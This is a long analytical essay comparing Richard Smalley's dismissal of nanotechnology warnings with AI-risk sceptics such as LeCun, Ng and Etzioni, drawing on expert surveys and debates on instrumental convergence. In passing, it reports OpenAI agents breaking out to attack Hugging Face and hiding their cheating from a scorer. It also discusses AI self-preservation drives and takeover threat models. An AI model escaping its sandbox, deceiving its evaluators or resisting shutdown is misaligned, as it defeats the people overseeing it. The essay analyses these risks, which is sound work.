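If the child is awake for 12 hours a day, LeCun's figure is about 1.6 million bytes a second. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in only about 25 bytes a second and would need more than 100,000 years to read the same total as text. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from them. Much of what a child sees hardly changes from one moment to the next. A page of a textbook condenses years of other people's observations. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none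 of this visual information and still grow up with human intelligence. Companies also now train their leading models on images as well as text, and use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training reinforces whatever scored well.

LeCun's next reason was that "Agentic systems cannot exist without predicting consequences of actions, and LLMs cannot do this." Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, which required predicting consequences, though they predicted wrongly. LeCun may mean a stricter kind of prediction, based on a model of the physical world. If so, agents can evidently do damage without it.

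He also pointed out that no robot can do what a cat can do. This is better evidence, because people use their bodies to run power stations and chip factories. A machine that replaced them would eventually have to do the same work. But the Hugging Face attack required no body, and an AI system could pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so.

A new result may support LeCun's case against size. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study on 29 October claiming that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If other researchers confirm this, it would be evidence that companies have been scaling up the wrong thing, and also a reason to expect faster progress, since a laboratory could try many small models for the price of one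 big one.

LeCun hopes for that progress. He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). LeCun said in June that its systems might reason and plan "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". He therefore has a financial interest in the failure of language models, as other companies have in the models' success.

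It also limits what his argument can show about danger. In September he accepted that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge one day, though not within three years. Alliancy drew the awkward conclusion that, if only superhuman machines are dangerous and language models cannot become superhuman, the models to worry about are the ones LeCun wants to build. He would presumably point to the guardrails he proposes to build into them, but then safety depends on the guardrails, not on the limits of language models.

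### Whether current methods will suffice

Someone who calls dangerous AI distant may mean that current methods will not produce it, that no method will produce it soon, or that preparation can wait. People often shift between these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Many researchers agree with LeCun about current methods. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. They listed weaknesses in long-term planning, memory and learning from new experience.

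The figure is strong evidence that most researchers in early 2025 did not expect scale alone to be enough. But a researcher could give that answer and still expect somebody to add the missing parts within a few years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 52 per cent (54 people) thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. In the same poll, 23 thought AGI already existed, 25 expected it within two years and 20 expected it in three to five years, a total of 68. Since 54 and 68 add up to 122, at least 19 of the 103 must have thought both that AGI would take a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

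The poll is too small to give reliable percentages for the whole field, but it shows that doubting current methods is compatible with expecting AGI soon, because some researchers do both.

### How soon, and when to prepare

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the typical answers from all four rounds, the latest from December 2024.

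These dates matter for preparation because safety research also takes time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) made this argument before Ng's interview. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It argued that work should start anyway, because making such machines safe would probably take several decades. The last column below assumes 30 years.

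| Survey | Even chance by | Years away | Latest start for 30 years of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2031 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2029 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2017 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2012 |

Under the 2016 forecast, researchers could have waited another 15 years to start, but under the 2023 survey's forecast, they should have started six years before the survey. Both start dates may be too late, because there is an even chance that the machines will arrive before the forecast date.

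The forecasts are unreliable. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation and when they could take over every task. The date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it.

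The chance of an early arrival is not negligible even on the 2098 forecast, which a sceptic can reasonably quote. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of arrival is the same every year. An even chance by 2042 means about an 18 per cent chance in the first five years after the survey, and an even chance by 2098 means about 5 per cent. Anyone who wants to put off all preparation has to be confident that the early years are safe, and forecasts that vary this much do not justify that confidence.

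The best argument for waiting is Ng's remark in 2015 that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Research on the wrong kind of machine may turn out to be useless, and if LeCun is right about language models, some current safety work will be useless. But some problems hardly depend on the machine's design. One is how to give a machine an objective that it will let people correct. This problem applies to any machine that pursues objectives, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of badly specified objectives by 1960.

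Brookings tried to take a middle position in July 2025. It cited the Mars comparison and concluded that there was "plenty of time", but accepted that developers would eventually have to deal with the risk. Its main evidence was that AI agents were nowhere near matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research. Fifteen months later, 26 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AI could already improve itself by helping to develop better versions. They may be wrong, but a judgement that there is plenty of time needs checking more often than once a decade.

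### Etzioni's survey of AI fellows

In 2015 it was easy to present worry about AI as an outsider's mistake, because the most famous people who had expressed it were Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) included the objection that none of them was an AI researcher, and cited Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI. He thought the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". LeCun later made a similar argument about drives.

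In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it has recognised for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the single question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None of them chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

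Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from the answers that experts did not see it as a threat. Russell was himself a counterexample, because he had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was worried. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the headline could just as well have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

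Dafoe and Russell also pointed to a survey in which Bostrom had approached the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This contradicts Etzioni's subtitle, but less sharply than they implied. The figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad, so it does not show how many respondents feared existential catastrophe.

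Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and defended his survey as "unique data". He did not explain how a question about dates could measure concern, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

### What newer surveys found

AI Impacts has asked researchers directly about danger. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

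The respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The average was about 18 per cent because some people gave much higher figures. AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, from 1,489 people, and found that 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

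Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not respond, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give an answer of 10 per cent or more, about 28 per cent of everyone invited would give such an answer, still far too many for anyone to say that experts are not worried. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

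The wording may also have raised the estimates. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, criticised the previous round because asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. Someone who has never considered the matter may well write 5 per cent to mean "probably not". This is less likely to explain the answers of the quarter of respondents who gave 25 per cent or more.

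The numbers are opinions about an unprecedented event, so nobody can check them against past cases. They are good evidence of what researchers believe, which is enough to refute the claim that experts are unconcerned, but they are much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. A person who rejects Etzioni's appeal to expert opinion should not then treat 18 per cent as a measurement of that danger.

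Staff at the leading companies have given higher figures. Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

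Ng and LeCun both attribute such warnings to the motives or delusions of the people who make them, but their explanations conflict. Ng thinks companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors and to persuade governments to restrict free competing models, and he calls the result "great PR". LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "completely deluded". Someone who is deluded about the danger believes in it, which a company cynically selling fear need not do. Either explanation could be true of some people, but neither shows whether the warnings are correct.

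### Unfamiliarity and unconcern

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked at how well AI experts know the arguments they are judging. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked how familiar they were with several terms and how far they agreed with nine statements. For six of the statements, the table gives the share who agreed, then the average answer in each group, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

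| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
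| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, since a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it. But a journalist could use the same survey to report either that experts are relaxed or that they are worried.

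Instrumental convergence is the main argument for expecting danger, but 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Only 15 per cent of the people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than humans, thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

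Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research. His data are compatible with that, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The groups are also small, and the 15 per cent amounts to about four people.

Worry may instead lead people to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for much of the correlation on their own. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship on AI safety, so they knew the terms and were worried before he asked.

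Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 ordinary researchers know a term and 80 do not, and that 45 per cent of each group call the risks overstated. The correlation between knowing the term and holding that view is zero. Now add ten safety researchers who all know the term and all disagree that the risks are overstated. The share calling the risks overstated falls to 9 in 30, or 30 per cent, among those who know the term and stays at 45 per cent among those who do not. The correlation is now about −0.14, although nobody has changed their mind by learning anything.

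Field also ran an experiment that gives more direct evidence about what causes unconcern. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including an essay by Russell and Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, then asked for their views again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough for him to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main reason for unconcern, a good explanation should make people more concerned. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

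People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, including many who must have been unfamiliar with the name of the thesis that predicts this. The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that fear comes from ignorance of engineering.

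The survey does reduce the weight of a simple count of how many researchers are worried. If researchers have never encountered the argument about instrumental convergence, their lack of concern should not count as an expert verdict on it. Their view may still be correct, and it may rest on a sound sense of what current systems can do.

### Who has changed his mind

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning that AI might threaten humanity's future, according to Antena 3's *„Este un dezastru”*, which draws on a *New York Times* interview with Yann LeCun. LeCun considered these fears absurd and says he never shared them. Hinton warned again in September 2026 that AI could form subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody had designed it to do harm.

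Paul Christiano has changed his view on timing. He said in September that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Other eminent people remain unconvinced. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the companies' alarm could be marketing before they sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called such warnings "made up".

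These changes of mind are some evidence against the old view that worry about AI is a mistake made by outsiders, since Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology and became alarmed after seeing what it could do. But LeCun also helped invent it, has watched the same progress, and is not concerned. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain this, because he discussed instrumental convergence with Russell and Bengio in 2019.

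## How closely the AI dismissals match Smalley's

Smalley had read *Engines of Creation*, and LeCun had discussed instrumental convergence with people who worry about it. Both had encountered the ideas they dismissed, so the useful comparison is between how they argued. The six questions below cover the main features of Smalley's case. The questions and the verdicts in the table are this report's own, and another reader might reasonably change some of the verdicts.

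1. Does the critic state the opponent's claim accurately?
2. Does the critic conclude that the thing will never happen, that it will not happen soon, or that people can control it?
3. Does the critic name a mechanism that somebody could check?
4. Is there an apparent counterexample, and does it fit what the critic claimed?
5. Did the critic meet the reply or change ground?
6. Does the critic also argue from public fear or harm to the field?

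| Test | Smalley | No drive to dominate (Zador and LeCun) | Too distant (Ng) | Experts not worried (Etzioni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | No, though Drexler's slogans misled | Not in the article; yes in the later debate | Partly | Yes on superintelligence, no on the worry about it |
| Conclusion | Never | Will not want to, then controllable | Not soon, then controllable | Not soon, reported as no threat |
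| Checkable mechanism? | Yes, with numbers | Yes for drives, hardly for control | Only a weak one | None, but a survey others can repeat |
| Counterexample? | Ribosome: fits the finger argument, not dry machines | Hugging Face attack: fits the inference, not the claim about motives | Progress since 2015: weakens his evidence, does not refute his dates | Russell: fits exactly |
| Met the reply? | Changed ground | Met some of it, then changed ground | Changed ground | Left the main objection unanswered |
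| Fear or harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the survey itself |

### What each critic attacked

Smalley objected to fingers that appear in none of Drexler's designs. Zador and LeCun made a similar mistake in Scientific American. They illustrated the fear of AI with HAL, the spaceship computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system in *The Terminator*, and asked why a "sentient AI" would want to take over the world. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to be sentient or to want to rule.

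The article still came close to the serious argument. It called the idea that an intelligent computer "will do whatever it must to survive" a science-fiction cliché, but assumed that a computer would need a survival instinct to behave this way.

In the debate that followed, LeCun restated his opponents' argument in terms they would accept, which Smalley never did. LeCun's summary, that a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, is almost exactly how Russell had put it. Smalley guessed that Drexler's assembler would use enzymes instead of fingers, and he was wrong.

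Ng told Splinter in 2015 that he saw no path for the software of the time "to turn evil", and that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the way to "sentience and consciousness". Russell and Bostrom's argument involves neither evil nor consciousness. But Ng was answering a journalist's question about popular fears, and many people did fear conscious, evil machines, which excuses him about as much as Drexler's slogans excuse Smalley.

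Etzioni did better than either at first, because his survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But he then mistakenly treated answers about when superintelligence would arrive as evidence about whether it would be dangerous.

### "Never", "not soon" and "controllable"

Smalley ended his last letter in Baum's feature by promising children that there would be "no such monster" as the self-replicating mechanical nanobot. Zador and LeCun were less consistent, calling an accidental takeover "unlikely" but also writing that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command".

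LeCun came closest to Smalley's "never" in the debate, where he wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody designed climate change, which many people consider an existential or nearly existential threat, and that fossil-fuel corporations had brought it about by pursuing profit. The example fits only if climate change threatens human existence, which is disputed. But LeCun had made a claim about every possible threat and given no argument for it, so his position was weak even without a counterexample.

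Ng's claim was much more modest than Smalley's. According to Fortune (2016), he accepted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about, and said, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this", though he didn't want to sit on one himself. Smalley never responded to Drexler's two requests for an independent review. People could agree with Ng and still support research on AI safety, but if they agreed with Smalley they would think a study of assemblers a waste of money.

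Ng, however, gave little support for his dates. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and added, "I don't know". When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, he replied that human-level AI would need new algorithms, and the interviewer pointed out that this did not answer the question.

The three kinds of conclusion also differ in what evidence would refute them. A single working assembler would refute "never". The arrival of human-level AI in 2040 would refute a forecast of several centuries. The claim that AI is "controllable" is much harder to refute, because a critic can blame each failure on the people who built that particular system.

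LeCun did this after the attack on Hugging Face, and so did Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan blamed "bad engineering practices" and said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He also predicted more such episodes. Both men may be right about OpenAI. But if they treat every escape as proof of bad engineering, they can't count any of them as evidence against their belief that good engineering would be enough.

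LeCun could make his claim testable by saying in advance what a good sandbox or guardrail would consist of and letting others try to break it. Smalley's claim was easier to test because he said how many atoms needed controlling and how little room there was, so other scientists could show that he was wrong.

### How the critics handled replies

LeCun's best argument in the debate had not appeared in his article. He wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he asked, why don't solitary animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? Domination would presumably help an orangutan get food.

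This is a proper reply to instrumental convergence, and researchers could test it by measuring how strongly trained systems pursue subgoals. But the orangutan is a poor test, because an animal that lives alone has few others nearby to dominate and can usually find food without them. An AI system working for a company depends on people for its computing power, permissions and continued operation, so it might gain much more by controlling them.

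Bengio worried that future systems might outwit people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, one network produces images or other data and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real examples. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. A network trained against a discriminator that never changes ends up producing only one kind of output that happens to score well. Likewise, a machine trained to satisfy an artificial judge of its conduct could learn to do so without behaving well. LeCun's later comments, as reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, dealt with other points.

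Even so, this was a better exchange than Smalley's with Drexler. Zador said that making a machine's values match human ones was an important, unsolved problem. LeCun listed four points on which he thought everyone might agree, then named the remaining disagreement. Smalley instead claimed in his last letter that Drexler secretly agreed with him.

People should drop bad arguments when they find better ones, but they should also become less confident for a while, because some of their confidence came from the argument they dropped. Smalley stayed just as sure of his conclusion when he switched from an argument about fingers to one about enzymes. LeCun still has "zero concerns" after moving from arguments about drives to arguments about guardrails, and from the absence of autonomous machines to the limits of language models.

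Ng's move from the Mars argument to the aeroplane argument was larger than either of these. But he made the two arguments years apart, and the technology changed a great deal in between, so he had more reason to revise his view than Smalley did between 2001 and 2003.

### Fear, distraction and funding

Smalley's complaint about frightened schoolchildren closely resembles one in Jordan's interview. Jordan told Cerf that talk of superintelligence is harmless as an occasional science-fiction topic but "very, very harmful" as the dominant discourse, for technology, for young people and for the mindset of whole countries. LeCun told Forlini that warnings from the heads of AI companies are "incredibly destructive for everybody", including a terrified public, and bad for the industry.

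Forlini agreed that the public is frightened. She also cited a *Financial Times* report that some staff at leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. Their distress matters, but it is not evidence about the danger, because people would suffer in the same way whether or not their fear was justified.

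Ng and the 2019 article make a different complaint, that fear of killer robots distracts from more likely harms. Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job losses. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered a similar complaint from the journal *Nature*, and called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They dismissed the complaint too quickly, because parliaments have limited time and research councils have limited money. But how much attention a risk deserves depends partly on how likely it is, so the complaint cannot replace an argument that the risk is small.

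Concern about funding also appears in both debates. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports that when two researchers wrote about deliberately malicious AI, some senior colleagues contacted them because they were worried about the effect on the development and funding of AI research. Smalley had a similar worry about nanotechnology.

### Earlier comparisons of the two debates

Very few writers have connected the arguments over assemblers with those over AI, and most who have were interested in something other than Smalley's reasoning. Andrew Maynard, who worked on the risks of nanotechnology in the early 2000s, wrote an article for The Conversation with a co-author. They call nanotechnology "the artificial intelligence of its time" and mention grey goo as its existential risk. But they draw a lesson about public engagement. They think nanotechnology did well because officials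 and researchers consulted a wide range of people, and that AI developers and politicians are listening too much to company heads and technical experts.

The longest comparison is the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, by a writer who studied nanotechnology in India and reluctantly came to agree with Smalley. It argues that the popular picture of nanotechnology as tiny machines placing atoms was wrong, but that the field succeeded through chemistry. Its examples of that success include the quantum dots in television screens, the lipid particles that carry mRNA vaccines and ever smaller computer chips. The writer suggests that AI could likewise succeed as a technology while the picture of a thinking machine fails.

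The essay is good on the history of the field but too generous to Smalley. It accepts both finger arguments, which experiments had already contradicted. It also credits him with pointing out the effects of viscosity and random thermal motion, which are much more prominent in Richard Jones's criticism than in Smalley's. Its comparison of the two fields' promises and finances has little to do with whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

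Yampolskiy has the most systematic list of objections to worrying about AI. It includes all three dismissals in the table, under headings such as "Too Far" and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried". But he mainly compares AI sceptics to people who deny climate change. Some remarks in online discussions treat Smalley's mistake as a warning to AI sceptics, while others treat Drexler's disappointment as a warning to people who worry about AI.

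This is far too little to establish a scholarly view of the parallel. The objections below are mostly inferences from the two histories, since there is no existing debate to summarize.

### Eminence and interest on both sides

In 2003 Smalley, a Nobel laureate, debated Eric Drexler, an engineer whom most chemists regarded as an outsider. AI once had a similar division between established experts and outsiders. In 2009 the AAAI assembled a panel of experts to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and according to Yampolskiy the panel was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The division was already weakening by 2015, when Ng made his remark about Mars. Splinter noted that Demis Hassabis, who founded the AI company DeepMind, had insisted on an ethics board when he sold it to Google.

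Eminent scientists today are on both sides of the debate about AI catastrophe. Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Bengio warn of it, while LeCun, Ng and Jordan do not. If Smalley's example shows that great scientists can be wrong, then Hinton and Bengio can be wrong too.

Yampolskiy objects that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, since knowing how to build a system does not make someone an expert on its safety. He writes that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. This is fair, but Hinton and Bengio also became famous for building neural networks. Jordan makes a related complaint that Hinton has never created a company offering "real services for real people". Jordan thinks better of Bengio, who works directly on safety.

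Disagreement among experts can still tell a reader something about whether a claim is true. The invented expert used earlier to weigh Smalley's opinion dismisses 90 per cent of false claims and 40 per cent of true ones. Suppose 1,000 alarming claims include 200 true ones, and two such experts judge each claim independently. The first would dismiss 48 true claims and 72 false ones that the second would not. A claim that divides them in this way therefore has a 48 in 120, or 40 per cent, chance of being true, up from 20 per cent at the start. The chance rises because these experts nearly always dismiss false claims, which makes a refusal to dismiss one strong evidence that it is true.

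But if the second expert declined to dismiss half of all false claims, perhaps because alarm brings attention or money, the false cases would rise from 72 to 360 and the chance would fall to about 12 per cent. The motives of people who give warnings therefore matter as much as Smalley's did.

Yampolskiy assumed in 2021 that AI companies would have an incentive to play down the risks, and compared them with tobacco companies that denied the danger of cigarettes. LeCun and Jordan now suspect that AI companies have an incentive to raise alarm. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun is more worried about large companies shaping regulation to protect themselves from new competitors than about extinction. Jordan thinks that companies preparing to sell shares want to be able to excuse missed targets by saying they were busy saving humanity.

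Both accounts are plausible. A company may gain from alarm if it leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and lose from alarm if it leads to a ban. Since the same interest could lead a company to raise alarm or to dismiss it, knowing that interest helps little in judging whether the alarm is justified. Critics of the companies have interests too. LeCun is raising money for a rival approach, much as Smalley had a research programme to defend.

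### Drexler as a false alarm

A sceptic about AI can draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Drexler warned in 1986 of machines that might destroy life on Earth, and some clever people believed him, but forty years later nobody has built the machines. Smalley's reasons were bad, but anyone who took his advice to stop worrying has so far come to no harm. LeCun may also be giving good advice for bad reasons.

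This is a serious objection, but the forty years without replicating assemblers count mainly against the belief that they were feasible and on their way. Drexler warned that such assemblers would be dangerous if people built them. Nobody has, so his warning about their effects is untested.

Forty years without an assembler should make people more doubtful that assemblers are feasible, but not nearly as certain as Smalley was that they are impossible. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader in 1986 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that assemblers were feasible and, if they were, a 50 per cent chance that somebody would build one by 2026. Out of 1,000 such cases, assemblers would have been built in 250, feasible but not built in 250, and impossible in 500. Since nobody has built one, only the last 750 cases remain, and the chance that assemblers are feasible has fallen to 33 per cent.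 If so few laboratories were going to try that the chance of success by 2026 was only 20 per cent, it would have fallen to 44 per cent.

Unlike assemblers, AI systems already exist and are improving. The warnings about AI could fail as Drexler's has so far only if progress stopped well short of the systems people fear. That could happen, and LeCun expects it of language models. But if progress continues, the warnings will be false only if the systems are safe, and the history of assemblers is no evidence about that.

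The essay on nanotechnology gives another reason to doubt the parallel. It argues that people in nanotechnology could drop the picture of tiny robots because nobody needed the robots to sell screens or vaccines. AI companies, by contrast, sell what the popular picture of AI shows, a machine that talks and appears to reason. By the same argument, they cannot easily avoid building the dangerous version, because customers want systems that act on their own.

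Drexler's record is also more mixed than the objection suggests. He warned about "thinking machines" in the same chapter as nanotechnology, and someone who thinks he was wrong about nanotechnology still has to judge the other warning separately.

False alarms can do harm, which supporters of caution sometimes forget. The Conversation reports that environmental extremists carried out a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers. Drexler is hardly to blame, since people opposed nanotechnology for many reasons besides grey goo, but the campaign shows that fear of a technology can endanger the people who work on it.

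Price and Connelly think ignoring a real danger is so much worse than heeding a false one that the standard for dismissing a danger should be very high. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and they treat that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Even that risk would mean an expected loss of 800 lives out of eight billion. Bengio thought a 99.9 per cent chance of success might satisfy LeCun and Zador, but it would leave a risk 10,000 times higher than that limit.

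Nobody could have met that standard for assemblers in 2003 either. If people applied it to every imaginable catastrophe, they could dismiss almost none of them. Price and Connelly partly avoid this problem by relying on expert warnings, and they point out that many leading AI scientists are worried. Drexler had little comparable support from experimental chemists. By their rule, AI deserves more attention now than assemblers did in 2003, regardless of how good Smalley's argument was.

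### The same tests for predictions of doom

The same questions should apply to confident warnings as to confident dismissals. Russell does well on several of them. He described LeCun's position accurately, and his mechanism is explicit enough that anyone can check the mathematics. But he also said that his point about the coffee robot "cannot be addressed", which is true of the theorem but not of its use as a warning about real machines.

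Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, and he illustrated this with a small equation. If X + Y = 4, he wrote, then X = 642 and Y = −638 is a solution, but not a natural or likely one. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in his own model. This was correct, but it left open how closely the model resembles the world.

Russell had gone further in a *Vanity Fair* interview that LeCun quoted during the debate. He said that a robot given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, and that if someone threatens it on its way to get coffee, "it's going to kill you". The first claim is nearly right for ideal agents with a task still to finish, but not for a robot whose goal is to switch itself off. The second claim is as unqualified as anything Smalley wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour after Google DeepMind clarified its instructions shows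 that a system can let people stop it before its task is finished.

Yampolskiy is less accurate. He uses the word "denial" for unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", but he means largely the consensus of the AI safety community. People who study a danger for a living are more likely than others to believe in it, just as members of the Foresight Institute were more likely to believe in assemblers. He also argues that nothing could be done to stop someone who set out to build a dangerous AI, and that this makes denial "scientifically unsound". His argument shows that AI can be dangerous, but leaves open whether such a person could obtain a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and whether others could defend against it. He does accept that the evidence about future superintelligent systems is weaker, and calls doubt about those "skepticism".

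The most confident predictions of AI catastrophe have the same form as Smalley's conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a claim about every attempt to build superhuman AI. To establish it, they would have to rule out every method of control, just as Smalley would have had to rule out every design for an assembler. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe needs to show only that the known methods might fail.
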